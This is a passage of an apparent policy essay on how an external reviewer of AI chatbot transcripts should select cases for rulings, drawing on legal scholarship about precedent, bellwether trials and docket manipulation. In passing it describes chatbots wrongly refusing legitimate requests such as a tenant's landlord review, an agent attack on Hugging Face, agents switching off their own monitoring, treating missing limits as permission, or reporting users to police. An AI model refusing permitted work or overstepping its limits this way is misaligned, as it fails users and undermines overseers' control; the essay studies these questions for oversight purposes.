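Judges may also change good rules too often, because a rule can give the right result 99 percent of the time while only its failures reach court. A reviewer who works from complaints has the same problem. Bad rules can last, too, because once a rule makes the result predictable, people stop bringing the cases that would expose it. With chatbots, rulings that are too permissive could last longer than rulings that are too strict. If a mistaken ruling made a model too willing to write hostile posts, the people named in them would rarely know that a chatbot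 had helped, and so would not complain.

### Policy made after notorious events

In *The Trouble with Cases*, Schauer and Zeckhauser (2010) extend the argument to legislatures and agencies. They point to the many American laws named after victims. The Brady Law on gun control, for example, is named after the press secretary who was shot in an attempt on President Reagan's life, although gun control mostly concerns professional criminals and domestic violence.

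Schauer and Zeckhauser compare a case to an object that casts a shadow. A policy based on the case should cover only the situations inside the shadow, which share its important features. But a famous case seems to cast a larger shadow than it does, so the policy ends up covering situations just outside the shadow, where the lessons of the case don't hold. Their example is the 2009 arrest of Henry Louis Gates, a Harvard professor, at his own home after a passer-by reported a possible burglary. The arresting officer taught other police how to avoid racial profiling. Both men were so unusual that Schauer and Zeckhauser could hardly imagine a less representative basis for a policy on police stops.

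Publicity can distort behaviour even without a new rule. Restaurants heard about the jury verdict against McDonald's over a hot coffee spill, but not about the lawsuits that failed or the billions of cups that hurt nobody. AI companies might react in the same way to a widely reported ruling and make their models refuse far more than the ruling requires.

A reviewer ruling on the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would be tempted to make this kind of mistake. A rule against agents exchanging messages might prevent a repeat, but it would also stop agents from cooperating on ordinary work. The reviewer would need to see how agents use messages when nothing goes wrong before writing one.

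Both papers rely on examples their authors picked, as they acknowledge. The examples show that a vivid case can distort a rule, but not how often this happens. The argument is also partly about ignorance. Schauer and Zeckhauser stress that appeals courts have no good way to investigate the other situations their rules will govern, but a reviewer with access to the pool can search for the other refusals and read a random selection of them in an afternoon.

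### Replies from Sherwin and Rachlinski

Two replies appeared alongside Schauer's article. Sherwin, in *Judges as Rulemakers*, accepts most of it but thinks that ordinary legal method offers some protection. Before deciding, a judge looks for earlier rulings and analogies, and so reads about other people in other situations.

Sherwin illustrates this with a dispute over a cave claimed by both the owner of the land above it and the owner of its entrance. Earlier cases had given mineral deposits to the owner of the surface. Looking for the comparison makes the judge think about a rule for everything beneath the surface, even though the fact that caves and minerals both lie underground doesn't settle who should own the cave. Sherwin suggests that one or a few contrary examples may be enough to stop the case at hand from dominating an appeals court's thinking.

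Sherwin acknowledges having no data to support this reply. Earlier rulings also give the judge a broader but still unrepresentative view, since they come from the unusual disputes that reached a court. A new reviewer of AI outputs would have few earlier rulings to consult and would have to find the contrary examples in the pool.

Rachlinski's *Bottom-Up versus Top-Down Lawmaking* argues that neither courts nor legislatures are always better at making rules. Some of the experiments it cites support Schauer. In one, by Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon, people decided whether a defendant was liable for posting allegedly defamatory material on the internet. The answer depended partly on whether an internet bulletin board was like a newspaper, which would have given the defendant more protection. Participants who read good things about the defendant's character were more inclined to find in the defendant's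 favour, and they changed their view of the newspaper comparison to fit the result they wanted.

This experiment is the most worrying for a reviewer because the sympathy affected the reasoning as well as the result. A reviewer might decide that a landlord letting out one flat is a business if the tenant is likeable, but a private individual if the tenant is rude. The reviewer would then apply that classification to everyone else.

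In another experiment, by Dale Miller and Cathy McFarland, people set compensation for a pilot who survived a plane crash and then died while walking to safety. They proposed more when the pilot had walked 99 miles than when the pilot had walked one, although the loss was the same. A reviewer choosing emblematic cases will come across many good stories, including near misses like this one.

Rachlinski then argues that courts have an advantage because they see a problem from several sides, while a legislature tends to see it from one. In disputes over credit card terms, for example, one customer may be suing to get money back while another is resisting a lender's claim. Judges who see both cases are less likely to mistake one side's view for the whole problem.

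Legislatures can also fit a law too closely to the event that prompted it. After chemical waste leaked into homes at Love Canal in New York State, Congress passed a law with strict clean-up standards that suited a residential neighbourhood but were wasteful for remote land. Rachlinski compares the law to a statistical model that fits its original data so closely that it predicts new data badly. Courts are less prone to this mistake because they can usually only award money or order one party to act, and because the next case brings different facts.

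A reviewer of AI outputs has less of this protection than a court does. A company can train a model to do almost anything, so a ruling could lead to a remedy as elaborate as an act of Congress. Complaints would also mostly show the users' side, so the reviewer would have to look for conversations in which the chatbot agreed to help and someone named in the conversation would have objected.

### A model of which case teaches the most

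Callander and Clark (2017), in *Precedent and Doctrine in a Complicated World*, ask which single case, once decided, would most improve the decisions that lower courts make on their own. Their model arranges cases along a line by their facts. Each position p has a true legal outcome, ψ(p). Courts should permit the conduct if ψ(p) is above zero and forbid it if ψ(p) is below zero. The further ψ(p) is from zero, the clearer the case and the worse a mistake is.

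For the tenant's question, position 0 might be a harsh review of a large letting company, and position 10 might be a post mocking a neighbour's looks. The refused review of a landlord with one spare flat would fall between them.

Lower courts can see the facts of a case but not its true outcome. The higher court can discover the outcome of any case it hears, but each hearing uses resources. Between decided cases, the outcome follows a Brownian motion, a random path with a known average trend. Similar cases therefore tend to have similar outcomes, but occasional exceptions can occur anywhere.

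A lower court with a new case finds the nearest precedent on each side, at positions l and r, and draws a straight line between their outcomes. Its best guess and the variance of that guess are

expected outcome = ψ(l) + (ψ(r) − ψ(l)) × (p − l) / (r − l)

variance = σ² × (p − l)(r − p) / (r − l)

where σ² measures how erratic the path is. The court permits the conduct if the expected outcome is above zero. The variance is zero at each precedent and largest halfway between them.

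Suppose the precedent at 0 has an outcome of +1, so the chatbot should help, and the precedent at 10 has an outcome of −3, so it clearly should not. The expected outcome at p is then 1 − 0.4p, which is zero at p = 2.5. The table uses σ² = 1.

| Position | Expected outcome | Variance | Chance that the lower court's verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.6 | 0.9 | 26% |
| 2.5 | 0 | 1.9 | 50% |
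| 4 | −0.6 | 2.4 | 35% |
| 5 | −1.0 | 2.5 | 26% |
| 8 | −2.2 | 1.6 | 4% |

The third column measures outcome uncertainty, or how little the court knows about the true outcome. The last column measures error uncertainty, the chance that the verdict falls on the wrong side of zero. Verdicts at positions 1 and 5 are equally likely to be wrong, but the court knows far less about the outcome at position 5.

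A ruling also changes verdicts on neighbouring cases, because lower courts redraw their lines through it. If the higher court hears the case at position 4 and finds an outcome of +1, the new line from there to the precedent at 10 crosses zero at 5.5. Lower courts will now permit cases between 2.5 and 5.5, which they used to forbid. If the outcome at 4 is −2, the boundary moves down to about 1.3, and lower courts will forbid cases between 1.3 and 2.5, which they used to permit.

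Lower courts are most likely to reach a wrong verdict at 2.5, the closest call. But a ruling there would leave a long gap, from 2.5 to 10, in which they still know little. A ruling at 5, the point furthest from precedent, would reveal the most about the outcomes, but lower courts are probably deciding most cases near 5 correctly already. Callander and Clark prove that the most useful case lies strictly between 2.5 and 5.

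In this example, the most useful case is one where the refusal was probably right. A reviewer who ranked cases by how evenly readers split would pass over it. This also explains why a court might take a case whose answer seems fairly obvious, because the surrounding cases may depend on how clear that answer is.

The model also covers cases between two precedents decided the same way. A ruling on such a case usually changes nothing. Less than half the time, the outcome has the opposite sign and creates an exception, with a new boundary on each side. Because these cases look routine, the possibility of an exception is a reason to occasionally rule on a typical transcript, even where the policy seems settled.

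Where there is precedent on only one side, the court should choose a case beyond where it expects the boundary to be. If a reviewer has approved one action by a new kind of agent, ruling on another mild example would reveal little about where the boundary is. It would be better to choose an action that is probably unacceptable, so that the boundary falls between the two rulings.

### Where AI outputs depart from the model

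Callander and Clark assume that lower courts hear cases spread evenly along the line, but chatbot conversations cluster. If 2,000 of the 3,000 refusals lie near position 7 and only 50 near position 4, a ruling at 7 may be worth more than one at 4, even though the verdicts near 7 are less doubtful. This is the best argument for typical cases based on the model, and a reviewer can test it by counting similar transcripts in a random sample.

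Placing cases on a single line is a bigger simplification. The tenant's case depends on how private the landlord is, whether the claims are true, how hostile the language is and what personal details it contains. Schauer and Zeckhauser simulated how quickly extra facts weaken precedent. In their simulation, precedent settles a new case only if the new case is at least as bad in every respect as a case the defendant lost, or at least as mild in every respect as a case the defendant won. After 100 decided cases, precedent left fewer than 2 percent of new cases open if one fact mattered. The share was over 20 percent with two facts, almost half with three and practically all with ten. This test is stricter than drawing a line between precedents, and lawyers can often guess how a court would weigh the facts. Even so, twenty rulings won't cover a question that depends on many facts, so the reviewer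 should choose cases in which only one or two facts are in dispute.

The lower courts in the model share the higher court's aims and apply its rulings sensibly. An AI company, however, may disagree with a ruling and read it as narrowly as possible. An AI model trained on the ruling may not interpolate at all. It might learn to help anyone who mentions a boiler, or change its answer when the user rephrases the request.

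In the model, the higher court also observes the true outcome without error, and everyone knows the drift and variance of the path. Human readers are less reliable, as the disagreements in Koomullil's study of grants showed. If a reviewer rules wrongly, the error spreads to neighbouring cases, so the reviewer should be surer of the answer before choosing a case that will influence many others.

The direction of the model's result probably holds despite these problems, but the exact positions do not. A reviewer could put the candidates in rough order, mark where the earlier rulings fall, and look for a wide gap between rulings that contains many conversations and doubtful verdicts.

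### Test cases in mass litigation

American courts have long chosen a few cases to stand for thousands. When large numbers of people sue one company over the same product or accident, a judge may hold a few bellwether trials first, mainly to show both sides what the remaining claims might be worth.

In *In re Chevron* (1997), about 3,000 people claimed that pollution from an old oil storage site had harmed them or their property. The trial judge planned to try 30 of the claims together, with 15 chosen by the plaintiffs and 15 by Chevron, and to apply the findings on Chevron's liability to everyone else. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit let the trial go ahead but barred applying its results to the remaining claims. It held that a trial of the 15 best and 15 worst cases could not represent the rest, and that results could be extended to other claims only if the cases tried were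 a random sample large enough to be reliable.

To illustrate the objection, suppose 300 of the 3,000 claims were strong. About half of the two sides' picks would be strong, compared with a tenth of all the claims. In Callander and Clark's terms, the picks also lie at opposite ends of the line, so they leave the most doubt about the middle.

Random selection has also met legal trouble. Robert Parker, who wrote the *Chevron* opinion, was earlier the trial judge in *Cimino v. Raymark*, which involved 2,298 asbestos claims. Parker had juries decide 160 claims drawn at random from five disease groups and applied the average awards to the others. In 1998 the Fifth Circuit rejected the plan, partly because the defendants were entitled to a jury's decision on each person's damages. An average can be accurate for the group without justifying the result in any one case. A reviewer who has to give reasons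 for each ruling will face the same difficulty.

Most bellwether trials now bind only the people in them, and judges choose the cases in different ways. In 2008 the law professor Alexandra Lahav defended trials of random samples large enough to support conclusions about the remaining claims. The same year Eldon Fallon, the federal judge who oversaw the litigation over the painkiller Vioxx, and two co-authors warned that random draws may miss important kinds of claim. They preferred to assemble a varied pool of cases and let the lawyers help choose from it. A federal rule on managing such litigation, in force since December 2025, doesn't prescribe a method.

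| Who chooses | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Neither side can tilt the selection | A small draw may miss an important group or pick a defective case |
| The parties | They know the files and find the strongest examples | The picks are extreme, and their average means little |
| The judge | Can cover the main kinds of claim | Knows the files less well and may favour a pet theory |

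A small number of cases limits what any selection method can show. 3M lost 10 of the 16 trials over its military earplugs, and in 2023 it agreed to pay about $6 billion to settle roughly a quarter of a million claims. Even if those 16 trials had been a random sample, the plaintiffs' true success rate could have been anywhere from about 35 to 85 percent. Twenty rulings on a model's outputs would be little better for estimating how often the model errs.

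A combined method would suit a reviewer of AI outputs better than any of the three. The reviewer decides which question needs an answer, randomly selects perhaps thirty transcripts that raise it, and rules on the first one without defects that would interfere with answering it. Publishing the reason for skipping each transcript would let others check whether the supposed defects were real.

### When to use one case and when to use several

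A typical case is the better choice when one kind of conversation makes up much of the problem and the ruling will apply directly to it. It is also better when the company insists that the complaints are flukes. If most refusals to criticise private individuals involve claims that the chatbot can't check, the reviewer should rule on one of those and leave the tenant's more appealing story for later.

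An emblematic case is preferable when the answer doesn't depend on how often the question arises. For example, a clean case will produce clearer reasons than an average one when the question is whether a model may apply one country's speech restrictions to users in another. An emblematic case is also preferable for rare and serious events. Schauer's warning still applies, so the reviewer should read a random selection of related transcripts before studying the striking one, because anchoring is hard to undo. If the draft ruling gives absurd results for several of those transcripts, it is too broad. If few related transcripts exist, the reviewer can decide the one case on narrow grounds and wait for more before announcing a general rule, as Schauer recommends to courts.

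Neither kind of case is enough if the question is where to draw a line. One ruling that permits a review of a landlord doesn't tell anyone what would be forbidden. The reviewer can instead decide a small set of contrasting cases together, chosen so that one important fact changes at a time:

- a truthful review of a landlord with one spare flat
- the same review, where the user never says whether it is true
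- the same review with the landlord's home address added
- the same complaints in a post about a neighbour who sells nothing

The Supreme Court did something similar in 2003, when it ruled on two University of Michigan admissions policies on the same day, and each decision made the other easier to understand. It upheld the law school's policy, which considered race as one part of an individual assessment, and struck down the undergraduate policy, which gave minority applicants a fixed number of points.

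Rachlinski describes an experiment by Cass Sunstein and colleagues in which participants set punitive damages for an outrageous fraud, for a serious injury caused by a reckless manufacturer, or for both. Those who saw only one case gave more for the fraud, while those who saw both gave more for the injury. People who see a single case seem to compare it with others of its kind, and this fraud was shocking compared with other frauds. A reviewer who reads a refusal alone may likewise judge it only against other refusals, and forget to compare it with a post that could drive someone from their home.

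The experiment also shows that the verdict on a transcript can change depending on which others are shown with it. Next to a vicious post about a neighbour, almost any review of a landlord will look mild. Panel members could guard against this by recording a verdict on each transcript alone before they see the set, and explaining any change in the ruling. At least one transcript in the set should be drawn at random, so that the comparison includes something ordinary.

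A set of cases takes more work than a single case but less than four separate rulings, because the cases share most of their facts. The support for using a set is indirect. It comes from Sherwin's argument about judges and from experiments on damages, not from tests with reviewers of AI outputs. A set is still the best option for a question like the tenant's, where the company needs a boundary it can apply to thousands of conversations. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether an agent may ever switch off its own monitoring, one clear case is enough.

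## Protecting the selection from manipulation

A reviewer who knows what kind of case to look for still depends on other people for many of the candidates. Some of those people will gain or lose from the ruling, and they can influence which cases are reviewed without lying.

### How interested parties shape a docket

A company that chooses which cases to refer can pick ones where it behaved well or the answer is easy. If it referred twenty cases in which its AI refused to help an obvious stalker, the reviewer would uphold every refusal, and the company could advertise a perfect record.

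Such referrals could also distort the rule. *Hard Cases Make Bad Law?* (Shahshahani, 2021) gives the example of the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans from unreasonable searches. Courts have developed it almost entirely in criminal trials, where a ruling for privacy might free a guilty person. Shahshahani argues that judges' reluctance to free guilty people has eroded everyone's privacy. Similarly, if a reviewer used stalkers' requests to work out the rule on criticising private individuals, the rule could fail honest tenants.

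A company can also turn an awkward case into a bad vehicle for review. *Gaming Certiorari* (Nielson and Stancil, 2022) describes how lower-court judges can influence which cases the Supreme Court takes. A judge who expects the justices to disagree with a decision can write it so that reviewing it seems more effort than it is worth, and one who expects them to agree can make the case unusually easy to take. Most of the evidence that judges do this is anecdotal. An AI company could discourage review in a similar way by giving two grounds for every refusal, such as harassment and privacy, so that a ruling on one of them would leave the outcome unchanged.

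Advocates look for the case that most favours their side, and the transcripts they nominate could be genuine. A tenants' union would nominate a transcript from a tenant with a broken boiler, while a landlords' association would nominate one in which the user made up a story about an elderly widow with one flat to let.

Petitioners also exaggerate conflicts, because their lawyers know that the Supreme Court looks for them. *Strategic Auditing in a Political Hierarchy* (Cameron, Segal and Songer, 2000) cites research by Sidney Ulmer, who found that more than half of petitions alleged a conflict with precedent and more than a tenth alleged at least six. Ulmer then tried to pick out the real conflicts and found that they predicted whether the Court would grant review better than any other cue. The justices evidently discount many of the exaggerated claims, but someone still has to read them.

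The crudest way to manipulate a review is to find out which cases the reviewer will examine and fix only those. In 2018 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, brought charges over a leak from the PCAOB, the inspector of audit firms. According to the SEC's *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data*, a PCAOB supervisor named Brian Sweet allegedly downloaded confidential inspection material while preparing to leave for a job at KPMG. Inspectors had found deficiencies in nearly half of the KPMG audits they examined in 2013. The SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019) describes how the firm used stolen information about coming inspections to alter audit work it had already finished. Inspectors who gave the altered files good marks would have learned nothing from them about the quality of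 KPMG's other audits.

### A model of when to review

Cameron, Segal and Songer ask how a higher court should choose cases when the lower court knows more about them and wants different results. Their players are one higher court and one lower court, which disagree about how intrusive a police search may be before judges should exclude the evidence it produced. The intrusiveness of a search, x, has two parts:

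x = v + t

Here v covers facts that anyone can see, such as whether the police searched a car or a home and whether they had a warrant. The other part, t, covers questions that require a close study of the testimony, such as whether the police had good enough grounds to search.

The lower court knows both parts and admits or excludes the evidence. The higher court sees only v and the ruling. It can let the ruling stand, or review the case at a loss of k, learn t, and reverse the ruling if it disagrees. Each court loses 1 if the case ends wrongly by its own standard, and the lower court loses a further e if the higher court reverses it.

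Suppose the lower court is more liberal than the higher court. It wants to exclude the evidence whenever x is at least 0, while the higher court wants to exclude it only when x is at least 1, so they disagree about searches between 0 and 1. If the lower court admits the evidence, the higher court has no reason to review the case, because it would accept any search that the lower court accepts. Cameron and colleagues call this the "Nixon goes to China" principle, meaning that a decision against someone's known leaning is easy to believe.

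An exclusion is suspect, since the search may have been one that the higher court would allow. Suppose k and e are both 1/2 and t follows a standard normal distribution. If the lower court excluded the evidence from every search above 0, the chance that a given exclusion was one of the disputed ones would be

[Φ(1 − v) − Φ(−v)] / [1 − Φ(−v)]

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. A review is worthwhile if this chance exceeds k. The two are equal when v is about 0.69. Above that threshold, the search looks so intrusive that the higher court leaves the exclusion alone.

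Below 0.69, the higher court can't settle on a fixed habit. If it reviewed every exclusion, the lower court would stop excluding evidence in disputed cases and the reviews would be wasted. If it reviewed none, the lower court would exclude whatever it liked. The higher court therefore reviews at random, just often enough to leave the lower court indifferent. In a disputed case, the lower court loses 1 if it gives in and admits the evidence. If it excludes the evidence and a review follows, it loses 1 + e. These balance when the probability of review, r, satisfies

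r × (1 + e) = 1, so r = 1 / (1 + e) = 2/3

The lower court randomises too. When v is 0.3, it excludes the evidence in about 64 percent of disputed cases, which makes a review only just worth the effort.

Raising e to 2 would cut the review rate to one in three, so the reviewer can read less when its reversals hurt more. Halving k to 1/4 would raise the threshold from 0.69 to about 1.5, and fewer exclusions would be safe from review.

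The model implies that if an AI company is known to prefer refusing, a reviewer should concentrate on refusals of requests that look harmless and spend little time on requests the company allowed. But a company's leaning is harder to establish than a judge's, because a company may want both to avoid bad publicity, which favours refusing, and to keep customers, which favours agreeing. If the reviewer guessed the leaning wrong, most of the errors would be in transcripts that nobody read.

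### The test on search-and-seizure cases

Cameron and colleagues tested these predictions on 274 federal appeals court decisions that the losing side asked the Supreme Court to review between 1972 and 1986. The Court was almost certainly more conservative about searches then than most of the judges below it. The original random sample of more than 1,100 decisions, drawn from a longer period, contained only 18 reviewed cases, so the researchers added all the other reviewed cases and weighted the data to correct for the addition. They scored each search from its visible facts and estimated the leaning of the judge who wrote the opinion from details such as the appointing president and any experience as a prosecutor.

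The table shows the estimated chance that the Supreme Court took the case. The chance was 7 percent across all search-and-seizure petitions under the same chief justice.

| Lower court's ruling | Less intrusive searches | More intrusive searches |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted the evidence | About 0% | About 0%, rising to 15% for the most intrusive |
| Excluded it, liberal judge | About 50% | About 50% |
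| Excluded it, more conservative judge | About 50% | About 18% |

The gap between admitted and excluded evidence is large and statistically significant. The drop from 50 to 18 percent fits the prediction that the threshold is lower for judges closer to the Court's views, but it is not significant at the usual 5 percent level.

The large gap may also partly reflect who asked for review. After an exclusion, that party is usually the government, and the Court grants the federal government's petitions unusually often. The study also covers only one field of law under one chief justice.

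### Signals and indices

The model relies on a distinction between signals and indices that Robert Jervis drew in the study of international relations and H. W. Perry later applied to certiorari. The sender can manipulate a signal, such as a lawyer's claim that courts disagree, but not an index, such as the fact that the police searched a home. In the model, the lower court's ruling is a signal and the visible facts are an index.

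A signal can still be credible if a dishonest sender would gain nothing by sending it, as when a liberal court admits evidence. Otherwise the reviewer needs an index to check it against. For AI transcripts, the pairs might look like this:

| What the reviewer wants to know | Signal | Candidate index |
|---|---|---|
| How often the question arises | The nominator's estimate | A count in a random sample that the reviewer drew |
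| Whether the rule is unclear | A claim that the policy has a gap | A split among readers whom the reviewer recruited |
| Whether the exchange took place | A screenshot | A match with a second record that the sender can't edit |
| Whether the company has fixed the fault | The company's announcement | The reviewer's own reruns, with wording the company hasn't seen |
| Whether earlier nominations were sound | The nominator's account of them | The reviewer's log of what became of them |

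A measure can stop being an index once people know that it affects selection, because they then have a reason to manipulate it. For example, a campaign group can raise the number of complaints about a topic in an afternoon. Flags from the company's own monitor are signals from the start, because the company can change what triggers them.

### Why more reports can mean less information

Staff, testers and campaign groups can all alert a reviewer to a bad decision. *Whistleblowing and Compliance in the Judicial Hierarchy* (Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec, 2014) adds a whistleblower, such as a dissenting judge or an interest group, to the auditing model. After the lower court rules, the whistleblower can take on some burden to report that the higher court would disagree. Neither the whistleblower nor the lower court knows exactly how burdensome the higher court will find a review.

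In this version, some violations are worse than others. Suppose the lower court wants the liberal result in every case above 0 and the higher court only in cases above 0.8. A liberal ruling at 0.1 is a much worse violation than one at 0.7. A report reveals a violation but not how serious it is, so the higher court has to judge by the average seriousness of the violations this whistleblower reports.

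The next table applies Beim and colleagues' formulas to the values in their illustration, with cases spread evenly from 0 to 1.

| Violations the whistleblower would report | Chance of review after a report | Lower court obeys in cases up to |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.22 |
| Those below 0.44 | 36% | 0.44 |
| Those below 0.70 | 29% | 0.32 |
| All of them | 26% | 0.28 |

The lower court obeys more when a whistleblower might report it, and it obeys most when the whistleblower would report only the worse violations. If the whistleblower also reports milder ones, the average report is less alarming, so the higher court reviews fewer reports. The lower court then takes more risks, including in serious cases.

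Every report in the model is true, since a review would expose a false one. The loss of information comes entirely from honest whistleblowers reporting too much. Even a whistleblower who shared the higher court's aims and its full burden of review would report too much, because the lower court has already ruled and holding back can no longer influence that ruling. A reputation for restraint might help, but the model leaves that out. Anyone can nominate a transcript with almost no effort, so a real inbox would be worse than in the model.

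Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec later looked for these effects in real courts. Their 2016 paper, *Signaling and Counter-Signaling in the Judicial Hierarchy*, covers how federal appeals courts decide whether all their judges should rehear a case that a panel of three has decided. About 1 percent of cases are reheard this way. When one of the three judges dissented to report a violation, the chance of a rehearing was about 3 percent if that judge's general views were far from those of the other two, and 17 percent if they were close. A dissent raised the chance of a rehearing by 46 percentage points when the panel's views were far from the full court's, compared with 3 points when they were close.

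Likewise, if a landlords' association said the chatbot should have written the tenant's review, that would be stronger evidence than if a tenants' union said so.

### When an advocate's choice improves the rule

Shahshahani's models show that ignoring advocates and choosing at random isn't always safest. Like Schauer, Shahshahani assumes that a court may bend a rule to suit the parties before it, especially a sympathetic party. An impact litigator, a lawyer who brings cases to change the law, cares only about the rule.

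In the first model, the litigator sees one randomly chosen case and can bring it or pass. If the litigator passes, another random case decides the rule. Without a litigator, the court's rule is on average 1/48 away from the best available one, on a scale from 0 to 1. A litigator reduces this average distance, however extreme the litigator's views. An advocate with a long-term aim avoids cases in which sympathy would distort the rule, which benefits everyone else too.

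The result changes as the litigator gains more passes. Shahshahani examines this in a simpler model, in which every case pulls the rule to its own position on the line and the best rule is at 0.5. Working through that model for two litigators gives these average distances from the best rule:

| Passes available | Litigator who wants 0.7 | Litigator who wants 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random case) | 0.250 | 0.250 |
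| 1 | 0.229 | 0.241 |
| 2 | 0.217 | 0.259 |
| No limit | 0.200 | 0.300 |

A litigator who wants 0.8 and has one pass uses it to reject cases near 0, which would have produced a terrible rule by anyone's standard. With two passes, the litigator can also reject some cases just below 0.5 and above it, and the result is worse than chance.

Lawyers have to wait for a suitable client, but anyone with a chatbot account can write a thousand prompts and nominate the transcript that best suits their case. They can reject almost as many transcripts as they like, and extreme advocates do the most harm when there is no limit on rejections. A reviewer could let advocates nominate questions and then draw the transcript itself from real conversations that raise them. Advocates would still contribute their knowledge of what matters, but they would lose most of their control over the facts.

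### Safeguards and their costs

The most important safeguard is for the reviewer to draw some transcripts directly from the pool. Epps and Ortman (2018), in *The Lottery Docket*, propose something similar for the Supreme Court, which would add perhaps twenty to forty randomly drawn appeals court decisions to its docket each year. Every decision would then have some chance of being reviewed. The lottery could also turn up errors on which the lower courts all agree, which a search for conflicts between courts would miss. For decades every federal appeals court read the mail fraud law broadly, until the Supreme Court rejected that reading in 1987.

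Random draws use up time on cases that settle nothing. Epps and Ortman also worry that the justices might uphold the lottery cases without studying them. A reviewer can save time by giving most random draws a short review instead of a ruling.

Random draws alone won't deter much, either. If forty cases a year were drawn at random, each federal appeal would have about a one in 1,000 chance of selection. In the model of Cameron and colleagues, the threat of review only works if that chance is at least 1/(1 + e), where e is how much a reversal hurts relative to an unwelcome result. A reversal would therefore have to hurt at least 999 times as much. An external reviewer could come closer to that ratio by making each reversal affect more cases. If one bad refusal in a random draw obliged the company to recheck all 3,000 similar ones, the company would risk much more by ignoring the rule.

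The reviewer should keep the inclusion probabilities secret until after the draw. If a company knew that the reviewer would read one housing conversation in 100 and one recipe in 100,000, it would know where to put its most careful staff. The reviewer has to fix the probabilities in advance to weight the results. It can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the file that lists them before the draw and the file itself afterwards, so that anyone can confirm that they didn't change. It should still announce beforehand that every transcript has some chance of selection. The drawback of this secrecy is that outsiders can't object to a badly designed draw until it is over. Because a company could learn the probabilities from the published files, the reviewer will also have to change them from one period to the next, which makes trends harder to measure.

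Logging a short reason for every refused nomination would help outsiders detect bias in the selection. *Certiorari in Important Cases* analyses the reasons for granting review in thousands of Supreme Court opinions. It finds that the docket changes with wars and depressions but also with the appointment of individual justices, and argues that the Court should explain its grants better. For an external reviewer, explaining refusals matters even more, because they are where a company's attempt to bury a subject would show. Writing reasons for 1,000 refusals would take about 83 hours at five minutes each. Petitioners would also learn from the reasons which claims to make, much as lawyers learned to allege conflicts between lower courts because the Supreme Court looked for them. To limit this, the reviewer could publish totals for each reason immediately and the individual entries a year later.

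Limiting referrals makes it harder for the company to fill the docket with flattering cases and for outside groups to flood it with reports. The company could be limited to a quarter of the docket and each outside group to three nominations per period, which would encourage groups to save them for the worst cases. For each company referral, the reviewer could also read a random selection of other transcripts that raise the same question, to check whether the company had picked an easy case. But the company often knows best which questions are hard, so a strict cap will sometimes keep out a better case than the one that replaces it. Groups may also split in two to gain extra nominations. Urgent safety reports should not count towards any limit.

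Conflict-of-interest rules protect the shortlist. Sweet's alleged downloads came before the move to KPMG, so a waiting period between the two jobs would not have been enough. Reviewers should lose access to upcoming cases as soon as they begin discussing a job with a company under review. Panel members with a financial interest in a case should take no part in choosing it or ruling on it, and nominators should disclose who pays them. These rules will shrink an already small supply of experts. Many of the people who can follow a long agent transcript have worked for an AI company or hope to, and critics already consider METR too close to Anthropic's staff. A panel that excluded all these experts would be more independent but might need the company to explain the transcripts.

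## Dividing a limited docket: a worked example

Even if the nominations are honest, a reviewer will find more questions than it can rule on. In this invented example, a reviewer has one quarter, a pool of 1,000,000 transcripts, and enough staff for 600 short reviews and 12 full rulings. The weights and probabilities are judgments, and another reviewer could defend different ones.

### Spending the short reviews

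Suppose the company's monitor has flagged 10,000 of the transcripts, and the violation rates are the same as in the earlier weighted-estimate example. This reviewer reads 100 flagged and 400 unflagged transcripts, as a compromise between finding cases and estimating the total precisely. The reviewer should find about 31 violations, and the estimated total should have a standard error of about 2,900. That leaves 100 short reviews for checking the numbers used to decide which questions get a ruling.

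The reviewer sends the bugs to the company and groups everything else, including complaints and nominations, by the question it raises. Refusals to criticise landlords, surgeons and former employers belong in one group. A refusal to give out a landlord's home address belongs in another because it concerns privacy. Suppose this leaves 30 eligible questions, each with at least one transcript clean enough for a ruling.

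### Scoring the questions

The reviewer gives each question a score:

score = transcripts affected × chance that the current policy is wrong × severity weight × chance that a ruling transfers

Multiplying the first two inputs gives the expected number of transcripts in which the policy led to the wrong result. The severity weight makes serious mistakes count more. The last input is the chance that the reasons given for one transcript will also settle the others.

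Three of the 30 questions show how the rule works:

| Question | Transcripts affected | Chance policy is wrong | Severity weight | Chance of transfer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May a chatbot write harsh criticism of a named private person? | 3,000 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 | 240 |
| May an agent treat the absence of stated limits as permission? | 400 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.6 | 600 |
| May an agent report its own user to the police? | 20 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.3 | 30 |

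The question about criticism includes the tenant's refused review. Most of the other refusals have less appealing facts, so the reviewer thinks only about one in ten was wrong.

The question about agents that report their users scores only 30 because it affects few transcripts, and the facts vary so much that a ruling on one would settle few others. A panel voting from memory might well put it first, since such cases get news coverage.

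A severity weight of 5 means that the reviewer would accept five wrongly refused reviews to prevent one case of an agent overstepping. A score of 600 means that a ruling should prevent the equivalent of 600 wrongly refused reviews, if the next quarter resembles this one.

Ratings from 1 to 5 would be easier to agree on, but multiplying them can reverse the order. The question about criticism might get ratings of 5, 1, 1 and 4, which multiply to 20. Reporting users might get 2, 3, 5 and 2, which multiply to 60, so it would rank higher even though its score is an eighth of the criticism question's. Safety engineers have a similar problem with risk matrices, which turn ratings of frequency and severity into priorities. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) gives examples of the illogical rankings that result. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found little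 rigorous research on whether these matrices improve decisions.

Some evidence supports multiplying real quantities. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) ranked AI answers for human review by multiplying the chance of an error by how easily someone could correct it and by its impact, then dividing by the cost of review. They tested this rule on 720 answers, half of them wrong, with enough capacity to check 144. Ranking by the chance of an error alone put about 43 correctable errors in the review queue, compared with about 102 under the full rule.

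The researchers planted the errors themselves and used fixed rules, rather than people, to decide which were correctable. The result also depended on weights they had set by hand. Raising the correctability ratings by 0.2 erased the fuller rule's advantage, although it still did better in 84 percent of trials with random shifts of up to 0.3. The fuller rule also left more of the severe errors unreviewed, because they were harder to correct. A docket reviewer faces the same risk, since a low chance of transfer can push a serious question down the list.

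### Which rankings are fragile

Changing one input at a time shows which guesses matter:

| Question | Input changed | New score | Effect on the order |
|---|---|---|---|
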